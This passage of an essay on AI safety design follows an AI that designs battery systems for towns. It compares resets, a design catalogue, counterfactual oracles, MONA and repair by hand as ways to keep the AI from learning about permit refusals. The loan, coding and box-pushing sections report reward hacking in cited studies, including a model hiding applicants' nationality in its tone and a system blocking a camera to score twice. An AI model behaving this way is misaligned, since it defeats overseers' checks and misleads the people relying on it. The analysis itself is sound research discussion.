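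Suppose the developers restart the town's AI before every revision. By revision ten, the implementers have dealt with all four objections and want only a better cooling layout. They give a fresh copy of the AI the current drawing, which shows containers 6 metres apart and a rating of 4.9 MW. The copy has never seen a refusal, but its own fire simulations would have shown that 3 metres was enough, and the town's original request, if attached, mentions 8 MW. The copy can therefore suspect that something other than physics shaped the drawing.

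The reset does remove the history of the 6-metre limit. The copy can't determine whether the limit came from a refused permit, a cautious engineer or an old fence line. It has no record of who objected or what evidence might have changed their mind. So the copy keeps the limit but loses most of the evidence it could use to model the fire authority.

Forgetting also causes mistakes. If the implementers ask the fresh copy to save land, it may move the containers back to 3 metres, and the authority will refuse the permit again. They can prevent this by marking the distance as fixed, but the mark is further evidence of an outside requirement.

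Developers could instead restart the AI only between projects, so that it starts each one with no memory of the others. Suppose 40 towns have the same fire authority. An AI that remembered the first refusal could design the other 39 batteries correctly, while one that forgot would be refused 40 times. If each refusal took three months, the extra 39 would add almost ten years of delay in total across the towns. An experienced contractor would avoid this by asking for 6 metres from the start, which puts the rule in the AI's first prompt.

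### A catalogue that remembers for the system

Drexler also described a more relaxed policy, in which the system forgets its tasks but keeps some of their products in the curator's catalogue, where later copies of the AI can look them up. He compared this to memoization, a programming technique that stores the result of a calculation so the computer doesn't have to repeat it. The catalogue would amount to a growing set of provisional if-then rules for engineering.

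Some of those rules could be institutional. If the curator adds battery designs to the catalogue after they win approval, a fresh copy of the AI might find 40 layouts there with gaps of exactly 6 metres. Restarting the AI would not change this, or stop the spread of the paired batteries that avoid the grid study, because every copy consults the same catalogue.

Drexler suggested storing designs in a compact form with adjustable parameters, mainly to make them more general and easier to find. This could also help here, because a stored battery design could leave the spacing between containers open and include a formula for how heat from one container affects the next. The AI would keep the engineering and choose the spacing for each project.

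The curator could also judge each design on its simulated performance before anyone submits it, so that the permit office has no influence on the decision. The curator would then have to exclude later revisions, because a version redrawn after a refusal might also look new and perform well. The catalogue would contain sound designs, including many that no authority would accept.

### Training on answers that nobody reads

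Resets and catalogues deal with information that has already reached the system. A different approach is to keep the consequences of its answers out of training, and the best-known version is for oracles, systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an oracle might choose answers for their effect on the reader. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

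1. Somebody asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether to hide the answer.
3. Usually the answer is not hidden. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the answer is hidden for good, which they call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

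The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when the oracle gives its honest expectation of F. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

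Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people saw were partly self-fulfilling, because the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions, but not for the published ones.

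Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that an oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer describes the wrong world, because the assumption is false once somebody reads it. This matters for questions about profits that depend on investors, but much less for questions about whether a beam will hold.

Implementer feedback is outside this scheme. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the oracle must have no influence on the data used to score it. A refused permit fails this condition because the refusal happens only after somebody reads the AI's drawing and submits it. During an erasure, nobody sees the drawing, so the fire authority never receives it and cannot refuse it.

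Permit decisions could be included, but that would defeat the purpose. The oracle could predict the verdict on a battery designed by a human engineer, and an automatic system could check the prediction once the authority decided. The oracle would have no influence on the verdict, which removes a motive for manipulating people, but it would still learn a great deal about the authority.

Developers who also want the AI to be ignorant could use a physics simulator to score the hidden drawings, so that its training would contain no refusals. But after a refusal, the town would still ask for a new battery with 6-metre gaps, so the prompt would contain the rule.

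Erasures would also leave some towns without a design, about five if 1% of 500 requests ended in erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second's answer. Dai adds that the scheme doesn't guarantee safety, partly because training may produce a system that pursues something other than the intended reward.

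*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI. The consequences of using its predictions must not train the current version or influence which version the developers choose. The Predictor also keeps no state between queries. However, developers may add observed consequences to a larger dataset for the next version, which could then learn of a refusal as one more fact about the world. That suits a system meant to predict people honestly, but it would only delay a design-only AI from learning about refusals.

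### Rewarding what looks good in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that could apply to designs more directly. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which consequences the system learns to pursue, rather than trying to keep it ignorant.

Over a task of T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions at each step i that raise the total of the current and later rewards, r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T. The system may therefore learn an early move that raises this total only because it undermines a later check. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking.

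Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can tell why each step is useful.

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

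- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA's measured score was lower, but its code did better on good tests that the model had not seen.
- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the rewritten version. The data were artificial, and nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary and scored almost perfectly. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
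- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid, the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the system could block the camera with one box and score twice. Systems that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA system did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that, in a neural-network version of the box game, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs and MONA led to it in none. However, the tests were small. The language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had told the coding model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

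The town's version would treat each drawing as a step. An engineer would score it before submission, and the fire authority's verdict would never enter training. Suppose the AI draws a 4.9 MW battery with an oversized cable and an empty concrete pad beside it. A year later, it fills the pad with a second 4.9 MW battery. Ordinary training on the final capacity could reinforce both steps, because the first makes the second easy. MONA would reinforce the pad only if the engineer thought it was a good idea.

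An engineer with 20 years' experience of the grid operator might see that an empty pad allows a second application later, and give the design a high score. The same engineer might mark down any drawing with 3-metre gaps, and the AI would learn the 6-metre rule without a single refusal. Under MONA, the engineer may not check what happened to a drawing before scoring it, but still remembers last year's refusals. The results of past projects can therefore reach the AI slowly, through the engineer's judgement.

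Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval scores. In the safest, the overseer considers only whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. In riskier ones, the overseer consults a prediction market or simulates the result. In the riskiest, they look at the real outcome, which recreates ordinary training. Institutional knowledge could enter particularly easily through a market, because traders could include former permit officers, and their prices would reflect the chance of approval even if nobody mentioned a permit.

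Approval based on outcomes also brought back the cheating. In a version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval score. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. If an engineer scored drawings by running them through a simulated permit office, the AI could learn to exploit whatever the simulation missed.

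Developers could choose an engineer who knows nothing about local rules and judges only physics. This would keep the rules out of training, but the engineer would approve designs the rules forbid. A trained model could replace the engineer, but in Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the system never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original MONA. That run was very short, so longer training might narrow the gap.

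MONA also has limits that have nothing to do with institutions. In their blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the AI still has a reason to make each drawing look as good as possible to the engineer. A pair of small batteries on one drawing would be a single step. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand, so the authors did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

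MONA and the counterfactual oracle restrict what changes the weights, but neither stops a system from using a refusal that somebody pastes into its prompt.

### Letting implementers absorb the failure

The simplest way to keep the system from learning about a refusal is not to report it. The implementers could ask for several designs at the start, choose the best one and repair it by hand.

In the simplified town, ten varied designs are enough to show all ten options for each feature, but the chance that one of them has all four features right is about one in 1,000. Implementers who know the rules can take the spacing from one design, the inverter from another and so on. Implementers may still get refusals while they learn the rules, but the AI isn't told about the refusals or which features the implementers used. But if they ask for ten more designs, the AI can infer that the first ten were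 not good enough.

The AI has then simulated ten designs, and the town builds an eleventh. A part that was safe in its original design may be unsafe in the new one. For example, moving the containers from 3 metres apart to 6 metres requires longer cables, which have more resistance. A short circuit then draws less current, so a fuse chosen for the shorter cables may take longer to blow. The new inverter may also need different protection. An engineer could check all this, but the town wanted the AI partly because it could do so faster and more thoroughly.

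Repair by hand is also slow. If an engineer needs two weeks per project, 100 projects take about four years of work. The AI will repeat the same faults in every new batch, because nobody has told it about them. The table compares the main drawbacks of each approach.

| Approach | Repeated mistakes | Human labour | Unchecked changes | How a rule can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart for each project | The same refusals in each town | Writing fuller requests | Few, because the AI redraws | Requests, drawings and the catalogue |
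| Train on unread designs | Refusals never correct training | Maintaining the simulator | Few, because the AI redraws | The next request |
| MONA | Whatever the overseer fails to foresee | Scoring every step | Few, because the AI redraws | The overseer's judgement |
| Repair by hand | The same faults in every batch | Choosing, redrawing and checking | Many | A request for more designs, or a repaired drawing |

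Repair by hand gives the AI the least information but creates the greatest engineering risk. It could suit a garden shed, where a competent builder can judge every change, but it is poorly suited to a lithium battery next to a town.

### Objections that must reach the designer

One objection to all these approaches is that some refusals are warnings. Suppose the fire authority refuses a battery design because its containers have no vents, so a failing cell could fill one with flammable gas. If the contractor cuts vents into the containers without telling the AI, this battery may be safe. But the AI will leave vents out of the next one, and another contractor may not notice. Keeping the AI ignorant would then endanger people in every town that used it.

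This is a strong argument for reporting the hazard, but it doesn't require reporting the refusal. An engineer can write a new specification and give it to a fresh copy of the AI as a new task. The specification might state that if one cell fails and releases its gas, the gas concentration inside the container must stay below a quarter of the level at which it could ignite. The AI can test this in simulation without knowing that an authority exists or that an earlier design failed. Developers can add the requirement to every later lithium battery project, so the AI still receives it after each restart.

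To decide which objections deserve this treatment, the engineer can ask whether the problem would remain if the battery stood on an island with no officials. The gas would still explode, so the gas requirement belongs in every specification. The 5 MW threshold would disappear, but a weak cable would still overheat, so the specification should include the cable's capacity. The 6-metre rule is partly a response to fire, so the specification could require that a fire in one container not ignite the next. The distance itself would apply only to this town's project.

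In this sorting, mistaking a hazard for a convention is worse than the reverse. The AI may then repeat a dangerous fault across many towns, whereas treating a convention as a hazard may make later batteries cost more than they should. When in doubt, the engineer should therefore pass on the requirement, even if the AI learns something about institutions from it.

Repaired designs need a technical check as well, but sending them back to the designer would show it the 6-metre gaps and the 4.9 MW rating. A separate system could do the check, since Drexler's architecture already separates the components that evaluate designs from those that generate them. The checker would see the final drawing, report any hazards to the implementers and return to its saved state. If it found that a fuse was too slow, the engineer could give the designer a new limit on how long a short circuit may last, without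 sending it the drawing.
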